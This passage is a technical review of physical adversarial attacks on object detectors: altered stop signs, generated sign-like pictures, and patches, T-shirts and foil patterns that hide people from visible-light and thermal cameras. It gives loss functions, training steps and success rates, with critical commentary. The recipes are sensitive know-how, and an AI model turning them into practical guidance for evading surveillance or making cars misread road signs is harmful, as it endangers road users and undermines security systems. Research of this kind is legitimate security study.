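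Unlike RP2's perturbations, none of these had been optimised to work at different distances and angles. In October, the same group therefore tested RP2's signs in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), running YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they detected the posters and stickers about as well as real signs. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates and considered the result too clear to need a significance test.

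They suspected that the manual cropping made RP2's task easier. Cropping an image closely around a sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find its own box, which is seldom exact, so the pattern reaches the network at varying offsets and sizes. The box may also include surroundings that suggest a stop sign. Resolution could matter as well, because RP2's classifiers took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which left an attacker fewer pixels to change.

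This tested whether signs designed to fool small classifiers would also fool detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues had never claimed that they would. Lu and colleagues' claim was also narrower than their earlier title suggests. They said only that nobody had yet produced a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### ShapeShifter and Faster R-CNN

The same group soon contradicted that claim in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), which describes physical stop signs that fooled detectors but needed large changes. Chen and colleagues objected that the altered sign was hard even for a person to see against its background.

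In *ShapeShifter*, they left the white lettering intact and changed only the red area, so that people could still read the sign. Because several of Faster R-CNN's region proposals may cover the same sign, Chen and colleagues minimised the average loss over all $m$ proposals:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L_{F_i}\big(M_t(x,\tanh(x')),\,y'\big)\Big]+c\,\big\|\tanh(x')-x_o\big\|_2^2$$

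Here $M_t$ transforms the altered sign by $t$ and places it on a background $x$, and $L_{F_i}$ is the loss for target class $y'$ in proposal $i$. $\tanh$ keeps the pixels within the valid range. The last term measures the distance from an ordinary stop sign $x_o$, and a smaller $c$ allows a stronger and more conspicuous pattern. Faster R-CNN discards overlapping proposals in a step with no usable gradient. The researchers therefore ran this step normally at each iteration, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and backpropagated only through the classification.

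One altered stop sign was designed to be detected as a person, one to be detected as a sports ball and one to cause any error. Each was filmed from a car moving at 5 to 15 miles per hour in a car park, starting about 200 feet away. A real stop sign stood beside the altered one as a control.

| Altered sign | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
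| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 (person) | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 (sports ball) | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 (bird) | 361 |

Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, so distance and lighting can't explain the misses. All three adversarial signs almost always worked as hiding attacks but were less reliable as targeted attacks. The person sign produced its target label in 47% of frames, and the sports-ball sign did so in 36%.

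Indoor photographs from RP2's 15 positions gave different results. The detector labelled the person sign a person in 13 of them. It labelled the sports-ball sign a sports ball in six and a cake in eight. At 60 degrees it recognised all three signs as stop signs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to leaving angle distortion out of the optimisation. The detector also recognised the any-error sign as a stop sign in three other indoor photographs, including those from 25 and 40 feet, although it never did so in the outdoor video. The camera, lighting and background differed between the two tests, and a single photograph from each position is a poor basis for predicting results over a whole drive.

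The signs transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested the indoor photographs on seven other detectors trained on the same data, and six of them detected a stop sign in every picture of the any-error sign. For the person sign, three of the seven detected a stop sign in at most four pictures, but the other four did so in at least 11.

### Disappearance and creation attacks on YOLOv2

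The RP2 group gave its own reply in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, so 1,805 boxes could report the sign. The disappearance attack lowers the highest stop-sign probability among them:

$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s\in S^2,\;b\in B}P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

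Here $s$ is a grid cell, $b$ is one of its boxes and $y$ is the stop-sign class. Early patterns failed when the sign moved within the image, as expected from Lu and colleagues' argument about shifting boxes. Eykholt and colleagues solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random during optimisation. They also replaced RP2's size penalty with total variation, because the size penalty produced blocky patterns that worked less well from a distance.

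They filmed each sign for several seconds, from 30 feet away until it left the view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign. The patterns were computed for YOLOv2 only, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well they transfer to another detector.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
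| YOLOv2 | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The poster transferred well to Faster R-CNN indoors but lost more than half of its effect outdoors. Even the lower figures may overstate the attack's effect, because Eykholt and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign. Their version of Faster R-CNN reported only objects with at least 80% confidence, so it may have missed some unaltered signs too. The stickers worked especially badly when part of the sign was out of view, probably because part of the pattern was out of view too.

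The creation attack, an appearing attack, first raises the confidence score for a box containing any object, and then the probability that the object is a stop sign. The loss function given in the paper does not match this description, because it becomes constant once the box confidence passes its threshold. When several copies of the sticker were placed on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed from within 10 feet, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers call these results preliminary.

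### How much of the objection survived

Lu and colleagues were right that fooling a classifier on cropped signs is little evidence that an attack will fool a detector. Both successful replies needed new loss functions that covered all the relevant boxes. The suggestion that shifting boxes might prevent such attacks altogether was wrong, because an attacker can include the shifts in the optimisation.

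Their doubts about distance, angle and voting are harder to dismiss. ShapeShifter failed at 60 degrees, and the YOLOv2 patterns were weaker outdoors. Nobody in these trials ran the videos through a car's tracking and decision software. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge this in the YOLOv2 paper, but note that their attack hid the sign in most frames, which should defeat a simple majority vote. Whether it would depends on when the remaining detections occur.

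### Longer range and wider angles

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, tested attacks at up to 25 metres and 60 degrees. Their hiding attack on YOLOv3 lowers the confidence of the stop-sign box and its class probability, and also disturbs the network's intermediate features. The researchers pass the altered sign and a clean one through the network, average each feature map over the sign to get vectors $v'$ and $v$, and minimise

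$$\alpha\,C^{\text{box}}+\beta\,p+\frac{c}{\sum|v-v'|^2}$$

where $C^{\text{box}}$ is the box confidence and $p$ stands for the stop-sign probability. The last term becomes smaller as the features move further apart. In a straight-on test from 5 to 25 metres, it raised the success rate from 53% to 60%. Using realistic backgrounds made a bigger difference. The researchers searched the web for road scenes and put the altered sign where a sign would normally stand, which raised success from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN.

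Backgrounds also matter when interpreting the tests. The altered sign fooled YOLOv3 in every frame when filmed indoors without its pole, but in 53% of frames when filmed outdoors on a pole. A bare sign in a laboratory is therefore a much easier target than one at a junction, which may explain some of the gap between indoor and outdoor results in other studies.

Zhao and colleagues' appearing attack is a poster 60 centimetres square, with one pattern inside another. The optimisation changes the whole surface when the poster looks small to the camera, and only the centre when it looks large. The full poster is meant to work from far away and the centre from close up.

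The hiding attack was weaker at short range, and the appearing attack was weaker at long range. Averaged over the four angles tested, the hiding attack succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because the detector recognises a closer sign more easily. On a cloudy day, the appearing attack succeeded in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, at every angle. On a sunny day, its success fell rapidly beyond 15 metres. Surprisingly, the hiding attack worked better at 60 degrees than straight on, at 83% against 60%. YOLOv3 did not become much worse at detecting an unaltered sign as the angle grew.

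They then filmed from a car at about 6 and 30 kilometres per hour, starting 25 metres away, on a straight road and while turning left at a crossroads. The hiding attack succeeded in 60% to 75% of frames and the appearing attack in 63% to 81%, with little consistent difference between the two speeds.

For some other recordings, they also report the highest success rate over any 100 consecutive frames filmed more than 10 metres from the sign. Outdoors, this was at least 93% for most of the hiding patterns on YOLOv3, even where the rate over the whole video was close to 50%. These 100 frames are the 3.3 seconds of video in which the attack worked best. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour covers the distance from 25 to 10 metres in 1.8 seconds, so it would record only 54 frames, too few for this measure.

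How well an attack transferred to other detectors depended on the detector it was computed on. Outdoors, hiding patterns made for Faster R-CNN fooled other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames, while the rate for those made for YOLOv3 was mostly below 20%.

### What an average over frames can conceal

In an invented example, a car starts 50 metres from a stop sign and approaches it at 10 metres per second, while its camera takes 20 frames per second. Attack A hides the sign in every frame except those taken between 30 and 20 metres away. Attack B fails in every fifth frame throughout the approach.

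| Distance to sign | Frames | Hidden by attack A | Hidden by attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 40 m | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 40 to 30 m | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 30 to 20 m | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| 20 to 10 m | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 10 to 0 m | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Whole approach | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Both attacks have a success rate of 80%. Suppose the car reports a sign when the detector finds it in at least six of the last ten frames. Under attack A, the car reports the sign on every approach, after six frames in the weak band, about 27 metres away. Under attack B, the detector finds the sign in only two of any ten frames, so the car never reports it. Even after a thousand drives, both averages would still be 80%, and the difference would not show up in them.

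The distances at which an attack is weak also matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 kilometres per hour on a dry road, so a car at that speed that first recognises the sign at 10 metres does so too late. The average also depends on how the car is driven, because a car that slows down near the sign records more frames there, which lowers the score of a hiding attack that is weak at close range. Reporting success by distance, along with the longest run of correct detections, would be more informative than a single percentage.

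### What a staged drive-by can establish

A staged drive-by can show that a printed pattern still fools a known detector when a real camera films it in real light and from a continuously changing distance. If an unaltered sign stands beside the patterned one, as in Chen and colleagues' test, the comparison also shows that the pattern caused the errors. One convincing video is enough to refute a claim that such patterns cannot exist.

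Estimating how often an attack would work requires much more evidence than these drive-by trials provide. Most of the results come from one or a few recordings of each sign, on one road and with one camera. The detectors were also general-purpose models that the attackers could download. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a safety system probably wouldn't use a detector trained to recognise sports balls. A wrong detection in a phone video also doesn't establish that a car would fail to stop, since production systems may retain an earlier detection after the sign disappears from view.

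A vandal might not use an adversarial sticker even if it worked reliably. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that it is easier to put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. Cars already have to cope with signs that are missing or have blown over, so designers have to handle undetected signs whether or not anyone makes adversarial stickers. This objection is weaker against appearing attacks, because removing a sign doesn't help an attacker who wants a car to brake on an open road.

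### Generated patterns that resemble ordinary pictures

More recent work on appearing attacks uses text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a written description. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make pictures that a person sees as a logo or graffiti but a detector reports as a traffic sign. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

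An earlier method of this kind, NDD, relied on the text description alone. It often left the word "STOP" or a speed limit in the picture, and 68% of participants in Ma and colleagues' user study took its patterns for real traffic signs. When a detector also classifies such a pattern as a sign, that is little evidence of a successful attack. NDD also succeeded in only 15.3% of one set of tests.

Ma and colleagues' method, DiffSign, crops the generated picture to the main object and ignores detections elsewhere, so that the optimisation isn't spent on the background. To keep recognisable features of the real sign out of the result, it masks parts of the description and adds a loss based on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The attacker can also set the style with a reference picture or further text.

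DiffSign's average success rate in physical tests was 83.3% over various distances, angles, light conditions and sign types. Ma and colleagues report that this is about 4.9 times the rate of Zhao and colleagues' method, which would put the older attack at roughly 17%. Zhao and colleagues had measured 63% to 81% for their own posters on the road. Different detectors and conditions could account for much of that gap, so the ratio describes one set of tests rather than progress in general. Ma and colleagues also report a 97% success rate against the sign recognition of two commercial car brands, which would mean an attacker doesn't need to know the model.

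The diffusion model has to be able to reproduce the target sign's appearance. In a test of DiffSign's components, attacks based on stop signs succeeded 82.2% of the time, while those based on Chinese speed-limit signs, which were missing from the model's training data, succeeded only 14.6%. Ma and colleagues added the style controls partly to solve this problem, since a reference picture can supply visual details missing from the training data.

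## Trials with patches carried or worn by people

People vary far more than stop signs do. They differ in build, skin colour and clothing, and the same person looks different from the front and from behind. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, believed they were the first to attack such a varied class of object. They add that people appear in many more settings than signs do, and that the human body has no fixed spot for a patch.

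Movement makes it harder for a patch on a person to fool a detector. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) point out that a person's joints and movements distort the pattern and change its distance and angle from the camera. They add that a surveillance system may have several cameras with different resolutions and viewpoints. Clothing also covers less of its target than a printed sign does, because a shirt leaves the face, hands and legs visible.

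### A cardboard patch against YOLOv2

Thys and colleagues designed a patch about 40 cm square for a person to hold in front of the body. The target was YOLOv2, and the training loop had four steps:

1. Run YOLOv2 on a collection of photographs and record a box around every person it detects.
2. Paste the current patch at the centre of each box, with random changes in size, brightness and contrast, a rotation of up to 20 degrees, and some noise.
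3. Run the detector on the altered photographs and read off the highest remaining score.
4. Backpropagate to the pixels of the patch, adjust them to lower that score, and repeat.

The detector supplies the boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand, and an attacker could train a patch on footage from the building they want to enter. Thys and colleagues presumed that this would work better than training on a general collection of photographs, but did not test it.

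The full loss is

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{nps}}+\beta L_{\text{tv}}+L_{\text{obj}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. $L_{\text{tv}}$ is the total variation that Sharif and colleagues used for their eyeglass frames. $L_{\text{nps}}$ also follows their work, but it adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour instead of multiplying the distances to all of them. $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the detector score that the attacker wants to lower. Thys and colleagues tried three choices for it: objectness, the class score for "person", and the product of the two.

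They tested the patches on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, with a confidence threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

Like Yan and colleagues, Thys and colleagues counted the detector's own output on the unaltered photographs as correct. Recall here is therefore the share of those original detections that remain when the patch is added. The 100% in the first row follows from this definition and does not mean that YOLOv2 found everyone. Random noise is a better baseline than no patch, because it covers the same part of the body as the patch.

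Lowering the class score alone worked little better than noise. It tends to make the detector report another object in the same place. One patch trained on the product of the class score and objectness came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector scored "teddy bear" above "person". Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that has no teddy bear class, while a patch that lowers objectness doesn't depend on a substitute class.

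Thys and colleagues also printed a patch and filmed people holding it. They write that it seemed to work quite well, but they give no success rate. The patch's position appeared to matter, probably because training had always put it at the centre of the person's bounding box. They acknowledge that their patches transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN.

### A model of moving cloth

Thys and colleagues suggested that a simulation of clothing might turn their patch into a T-shirt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured how a real shirt deforms instead. They filmed people moving in a T-shirt with a checkerboard print, located the corners of the squares in each frame, and matched the corners between frames. From these matches they fitted a thin plate spline, a smooth warp that moves each point $p=(\phi,\psi)$ by

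$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U\big(\|\hat p_i-p\|\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

The first three terms shift, stretch or shear the whole sheet. The sum adds local bends around the checkerboard corners $\hat p_i$. One set of coefficients gives the horizontal movement and another the vertical. During training, the researchers applied these warps to the pattern along with the usual transformations used in expectation over transformation.

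They also replaced the penalty for unprintable colours with a quadratic function that predicts how each colour will look on cloth. To fit the function, they printed 960 colours on a T-shirt and compared them with the digital originals.

The training footage consisted of 2,003 frames from 40 short videos. For the worn tests, the researchers recorded another 24 videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial T-shirt. Some of these videos showed people and places that were not in the training footage. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

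| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without the cloth model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with the cloth model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Xu and colleagues ran Thys and colleagues' code on their own footage, with a pattern of the same size. That method was designed for stiff cardboard, so its low score on cloth is unsurprising. In the fairer comparison, between the last two rows, the cloth model seems to have added about 20 percentage points when people wore the shirts. Both detectors ignored boxes with less than 70% confidence. The threshold in the cardboard tests was 40%, and a higher threshold makes a person easier to hide. The comparison doesn't include a shirt with an ordinary print.

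The shirt worked well up to about 20 degrees from straight on and 4 metres from the camera. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Posture also mattered because it affected how visible the pattern was. YOLOv2 failed to detect the wearer in 63% of frames when the wearer was running in place, but in only 32% when the wearer was sitting.

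In digital tests, patterns made for one detector succeeded on the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a pattern on both, repeatedly shifting weight towards whichever detector it fooled less. (Zhu and colleagues' rule for AdvAD shifts weight the other way.) This pattern succeeded in 47% of frames on Faster R-CNN and 53% on YOLOv2. Equal weights gave 32% and 60%, so shifting the weights raised the lower success rate but reduced the higher one.

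### Posters, paper dolls and sweatshirts

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, tested more detectors and a wider range of printed objects. Thys and colleagues had lowered only the highest score in the image. Wu and colleagues' loss covers all the candidate boxes at once:

$$L(P)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,I}\sum_i\max\big\{S_i(R_\theta(I,P))+1,\;0\big\}^2$$

Here $R_\theta$ pastes patch $P$ on every detected person in image $I$ with random changes $\theta$, and $S_i$ is the detector's score for candidate box $i$. A positive score means that the detector finds an object in the box or, for a one-stage detector, a person. Boxes with scores below $-1$, which the detector already rejects by a safe margin, add nothing to the loss.

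The researchers trained the patches on 10,000 COCO images that contained people. The table gives AP for "person" in digital tests.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Trained on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Trained on YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Trained on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The grey patch, which measures the effect of covering the body alone, accounts for more than half of the fall in AP on Faster R-CNN but less than a third on the YOLO detectors. Patches also transferred well between detectors in these tests. The patch trained on YOLOv2 even fooled Faster R-CNN slightly better than the patch trained on Faster R-CNN did.

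Wu and colleagues then printed ten patches as posters and took 630 photographs at 15 locations, including controls without a poster. The optimised patches still degraded the detectors' performance, though less than they had digitally. The YOLOv2 patch did poorly when someone held it upside down. The inverted poster has the same size, colours and texture, so the effect must depend on how the pattern is arranged.

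Wu and colleagues made paper dolls to find out why the posters were weaker than the digital patches. They printed photographs of people, laid small paper patches on them, and photographed the result. The patches on the dolls worked only slightly better than the posters, even though the printouts were faithful copies of the digital images. The researchers conclude that most of the loss in effectiveness comes from the camera's pixelation, compression and other processing.

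Finally, they photographed a person wearing printed shirts at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Including controls, they took 360 photographs. Shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not transfer well to other detectors, despite good transfer in digital tests. Larger patterns worked better, and repeating the pattern over the whole shirt did not make the shirts less effective.

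Average precision fell further than expected from the success rate because, even when the detectors found a wearer, they often drew several partial boxes. Wu and colleagues count a person as fully hidden only if there is no box, and count a box covering less than half of the person as a partial success. For an intruder, a partial box could be a failure, since it might still trigger an alarm.

Wu and colleagues also disagree with Xu and colleagues about whether simulating cloth deformation during training helps. They trained one pattern with thin plate splines, and it performed worse than their ordinary pattern, both on shirts and digitally. They believe the warps made the optimisation too difficult. But their warps simulated random crumpling and they tested on still photographs, while Xu and colleagues used deformations measured from film of moving people and tested on video. Measured deformations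 may improve a pattern even if random ones make it worse. Neither paper compares the two directly.

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) accounts for the curve of the body, wrinkles, angle and occlusion. Its reported success rate against YOLOv2 is 86.56% in digital tests. With printed clothes, the rate is up to 100% when the wearer stands still and up to 77% when moving. These are best cases, so they can't be compared directly with Xu and colleagues' averages.

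### Patches that pass for ordinary pictures

All of these patterns are conspicuous. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to try to make patches that look like normal pictures. A GAN includes a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture resembling its training images.

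*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes an attacker who starts from random numbers $z$, generates a patch $p=G(z)$, adds it to the image and runs the detector. The attacker then adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels, so every candidate patch is a picture the generator can produce. According to Guesmi and colleagues, the loss lowers both objectness and the "person" score. Hu and colleagues printed the patches on cotton T-shirts and paper and filmed them with a 720p webcam, according to their paper's supplemental materials.

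In several surveys, people found these patches significantly more natural than those of earlier methods. Hu and colleagues make a more modest claim about attack performance, which they call "competitive". There may be a trade-off between naturalness and attack performance, because a generator allows only patterns that resemble its training images, while optimising the pixels directly allows any pattern. Guesmi and colleagues, citing their own earlier work, report this trade-off in GAN-based attacks. They write that the AdvART method tries to avoid it by making patches that resemble paintings.

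Later studies also asked people to judge the patches. For *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), 40 participants rated nine patches from 1 (least natural) to 7 (most natural). Three came from the paper's own method and three from each of two earlier methods, and the paper's own patches scored higher on average. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. Its patches came closest to a real photograph in a vote on naturalness, and the paper reports that they were also the most effective of those compared against every detector tested. If that result holds, a better generator can make patches look natural with less loss of attack strength.

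Participants in these surveys judged the patches as pictures, so the results do not show whether a guard would notice someone wearing a large one on their chest. A pattern with a low rating might not attract attention on a street, because shirts with abstract prints are common. A natural-looking picture would not help someone avoid notice if they had to hold it up to the camera on a sheet of cardboard.

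### Textures for every viewing angle

A patch on the chest stops working when the wearer turns around. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) proposes AdvTexture, an adversarial texture that covers the whole garment. The camera sees a different part of the garment from each angle, so every part of the texture has to fool the detector.

The method first trains a generator that can make textures of any size, then searches the generator's input for the best local pattern. The search uses toroidal cropping, which treats the pattern as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom. At each step, the optimisation cuts out a piece that starts at a random point and may cross these joins, so a pattern can do well on average only if it works wherever the cut begins. As *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*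 (2025) explains, a manufacturer can then print the pattern repeatedly on cloth and make clothes from it.

The same paper, which mainly tests clothing against defences, describes a 2023 successor called AdvCaT. AdvCaT optimises a camouflage texture on clothes rendered in 3D, so the training images can show the texture on a curved body. Because camouflage is a familiar clothing print, the texture could cover the whole garment and still look fairly ordinary.

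In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested AdvTexture's central claim digitally. They cut pieces from AdvTexture and from Thys and colleagues' patch at random starting points, then measured YOLOv2's AP on INRIA photographs. The whole patterns were about equally strong, with an AP of 32.87 for the patch and 36.52 for AdvTexture. With the cut pieces, AP rose to 81.89 for the patch, so most of the attack's effect disappeared, but it hardly changed for AdvTexture, at 36.93.

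### Patterns that survive partial cover

Cheng and colleagues also found that hiding a small part of a pattern could make it much less effective. Masking 10% of the area raised the detector's AP from 32.87 to 51.47 for Thys and colleagues' patch and from 36.52 to 51.72 for AdvTexture. They suggest that optimising the whole pattern together makes its parts depend on one another.

DePatch divides the pattern into $n\times n$ blocks and erases each block with probability $r$ at every training step, so the remaining blocks have to fool the detector without the missing ones. The photograph shows through the gaps, and the grid shifts at random so that the block edges don't always fall in the same places. During training, $n$ rises from 2 to 6, and $r$ rises repeatedly from 0.2 to 0.5. Masking 10% of the finished patch raised the detector's AP only from 20.06 to 22.35.

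Cheng and colleagues combined this method with toroidal cropping to make clothes. Three people of different ages and heights wore them, and the table compares these clothes with AdvTexture clothes on YOLOv2. A successful attack gives a low AP in the digital rows and a high success rate in the rows for worn clothes.

| Test | AdvTexture | DePatch clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Digital AP, whole pattern | 36.52 | 24.64 |
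| Digital AP, 30% masked | 86.88 | 49.26 |
| Worn, 1.5 m | 77.78% | 100% |
| Worn, 3 m | 100% | 100% |
| Worn, 4.5 m | 33.33% | 86.42% |
| Worn, both hands in front | 54.63% | 85.50% |
| Worn, all viewing angles | 80.55% | 96.29% |
| Worn, outdoors | 62.96% | 68.52% |

Toroidal cropping, which makes the pattern repeatable, slightly weakened DePatch in digital tests, raising the detector's AP from 20.06 to 24.64. Covering the whole garment more than made up for this when the pattern was worn. Outdoors, DePatch succeeded in 56.77% of frames as a poster on the chest and 68.52% as clothing, compared with 36.11% and 62.96% for AdvTexture. Thys and colleagues' patch, also worn as a poster, succeeded in 59.26% of frames at 3 metres and in none at 4.5 metres.

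Cheng and colleagues define success generously. A frame counts as a success if the detector's confidence is below 0.5 or if its box overlaps the person's true position by less than half. They acknowledge that DePatch sometimes makes the detector draw a "person" box in the wrong place. Such frames count as successes in the table, although a security system would still report a person.

Cheng and colleagues planned 108 frames for each condition, 36 from each wearer, but some of their percentages do not correspond to a whole number of frames out of 108, so the number of frames must have varied. The older methods may also have been at a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues copied Xu and colleagues' pattern from the published paper, and that pattern had been trained on different footage.

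### Distance and scale

A camera captures less of a patch's fine detail from further away. With a 60-degree field of view and a detector input 416 pixels wide, a patch 40 cm across is about 72 pixels wide at 2 metres and 18 at 8 metres. If the pattern is 300 by 300 pixels, each image pixel at 8 metres is an average of nearly 280 pattern pixels.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, make patches out of larger areas of uniform colour. At every training step, an algorithm called SLIC groups pixels that are close together in both position and colour, and gives every pixel the average colour of its group. Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through the grouping, because a pixel belongs either to one group or to another. The researchers therefore hold the groups fixed within each step and derive the gradient

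$$\frac{\partial\hat C}{\partial C}=A\,\Gamma A^{\top}$$

for each colour channel, where $C$ holds the original pixel values and $\hat C$ the averaged ones. The matrix $A$ records which pixel belongs to which group, and $\Gamma$ divides by the number of pixels in the group. In effect, every pixel receives the average gradient of its group. The groups form again at the next step, so their borders can move during training.

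On the INRIA photographs, the two main patches reduced YOLOv2's AP to 22.23 and 16.28, compared with 24.97 for Thys and colleagues' patch and 92.23 for random noise. Grouping the pixels only after training gave an AP of 30.64, so grouping during training seems to matter. But the two patches came from a search over many settings, which may have given them an advantage over a single earlier patch.

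For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and showed the patches on a digital screen, so that they could change the patch while keeping the pose, position and lighting the same. They also tested a blank screen and random noise. Their new patches tended to lower the detector's score more than Thys and colleagues' patch at distances from 2 to 9 metres and at most viewing angles. The results were erratic, with sudden spikes at some distances, and every trained patch tended to become less effective as the camera moved away. The detector also became less reliable at detecting cut-outs without a patch as the distance grew, so a low score at 9 metres is weaker evidence that a patch worked than the same score at 2 metres.

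Cardboard does not bend or move, and a screen produces its own light. With real people, both the new patch and the patch by Thys and colleagues had only partial success and failed in most tests with shifts and rotations. The researchers also ran physical tests on detectors not used in training, but write that the transfer was not good enough to report.

### Patterns for infrared cameras

Printed colours have little effect on a thermal camera, which records the infrared radiation that objects emit. How much an object emits depends on its temperature and its emissivity, a measure of how efficiently its surface radiates. Aluminium foil has low emissivity, so it looks cold to the camera even when it is as warm as the clothing around it. An attacker can use foil to make a pattern of dark and light squares in the thermal image. Earlier attacks used small light bulbs or clothing with patches of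 insulation.

In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) optimised an 8 by 6 grid of squares, each with either low or normal emissivity. They wanted the detector's internal features for a person with the patch to resemble those for the background and differ from those for the same person without it. The two $S$ terms in the printed loss may stand for distances, because the loss would have the opposite effect if they were ordinary similarities.

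On a public collection of thermal street images, the patch reduced YOLOv5's AP from 98.28 to 37.77, with a success rate of 81.18%. The paper's abstract reports this drop in AP alongside a success rate of 95.59%, but that rate comes from images the researchers collected themselves.

The physical patches were made from aluminium foil and insulating tape. A second, switchable device has 24 squares that change emissivity when a small voltage is applied, so it can show one pattern for open country and another for city streets, where buildings give the thermal image a different background. The table gives the outdoor success rates.

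| Pattern | Foil and tape, countryside | Foil and tape, city | Switchable device, countryside | Switchable device, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82.42% | 52.78% | not reported | not reported |
| Made for the countryside | 91.18% | 31.03% | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Made for the city | 68.57% | 80.43% | 68.63% | 56.25% |

Matching the pattern to the background clearly helped, but the highest rates came from fixed foil patches. The abstract gives success rates of up to 91.55% for "dynamic patches", but the device itself reached 82.35% in the countryside and 56.25% in the city. The device has a coarser grid than the foil patches, which could explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues leave automatic sensing of the surroundings to future work.

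Here too, enlarging the digital patch from 0.18 to 0.28 of the target's size raised the success rate from 46.77% to 89.43%. A black square of the same size did much worse than the optimised pattern, so covering more of the body was not enough by itself. The patch transferred unevenly between detectors, with success rates of 85.83% on RetinaNet and 23.95% on YOLOv8.

### Wearers, places and detectors

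These trials involved few people and few places. Cheng and colleagues used three wearers, and Wu and colleagues photographed a person at ten locations. A pattern that works on three people may do worse on someone much shorter, on a person carrying a bag, or in a crowd. Xu and colleagues tested busy scenes, with success rates of 73% in an office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads, but Chen and colleagues tested only one person at a time.

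Most of the wearers were within 10 metres of the camera, and most of the attackers had full access to the detector, whereas an intruder usually wouldn't know which detector a building uses. Many of the strongest results are for YOLOv2, an old model that anyone can download. In Cheng and colleagues' digital tests, AdvTexture left YOLOv2 with an AP of 36.52 but YOLOv5 with 90.72. DePatch's repeatable pattern transferred better and left YOLOv5 with 52.65.

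As with the road signs, a per-frame success rate doesn't measure how long a wearer stays undetected. Xu and colleagues' shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames. If the result in each frame were independent, the shirt would hide its wearer for ten frames in a row about 0.4% of the time. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real figure is probably higher, but a system that raises an alarm after one confident detection would still catch many of these wearers.

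## Vehicle camouflage and tests in rendered scenes

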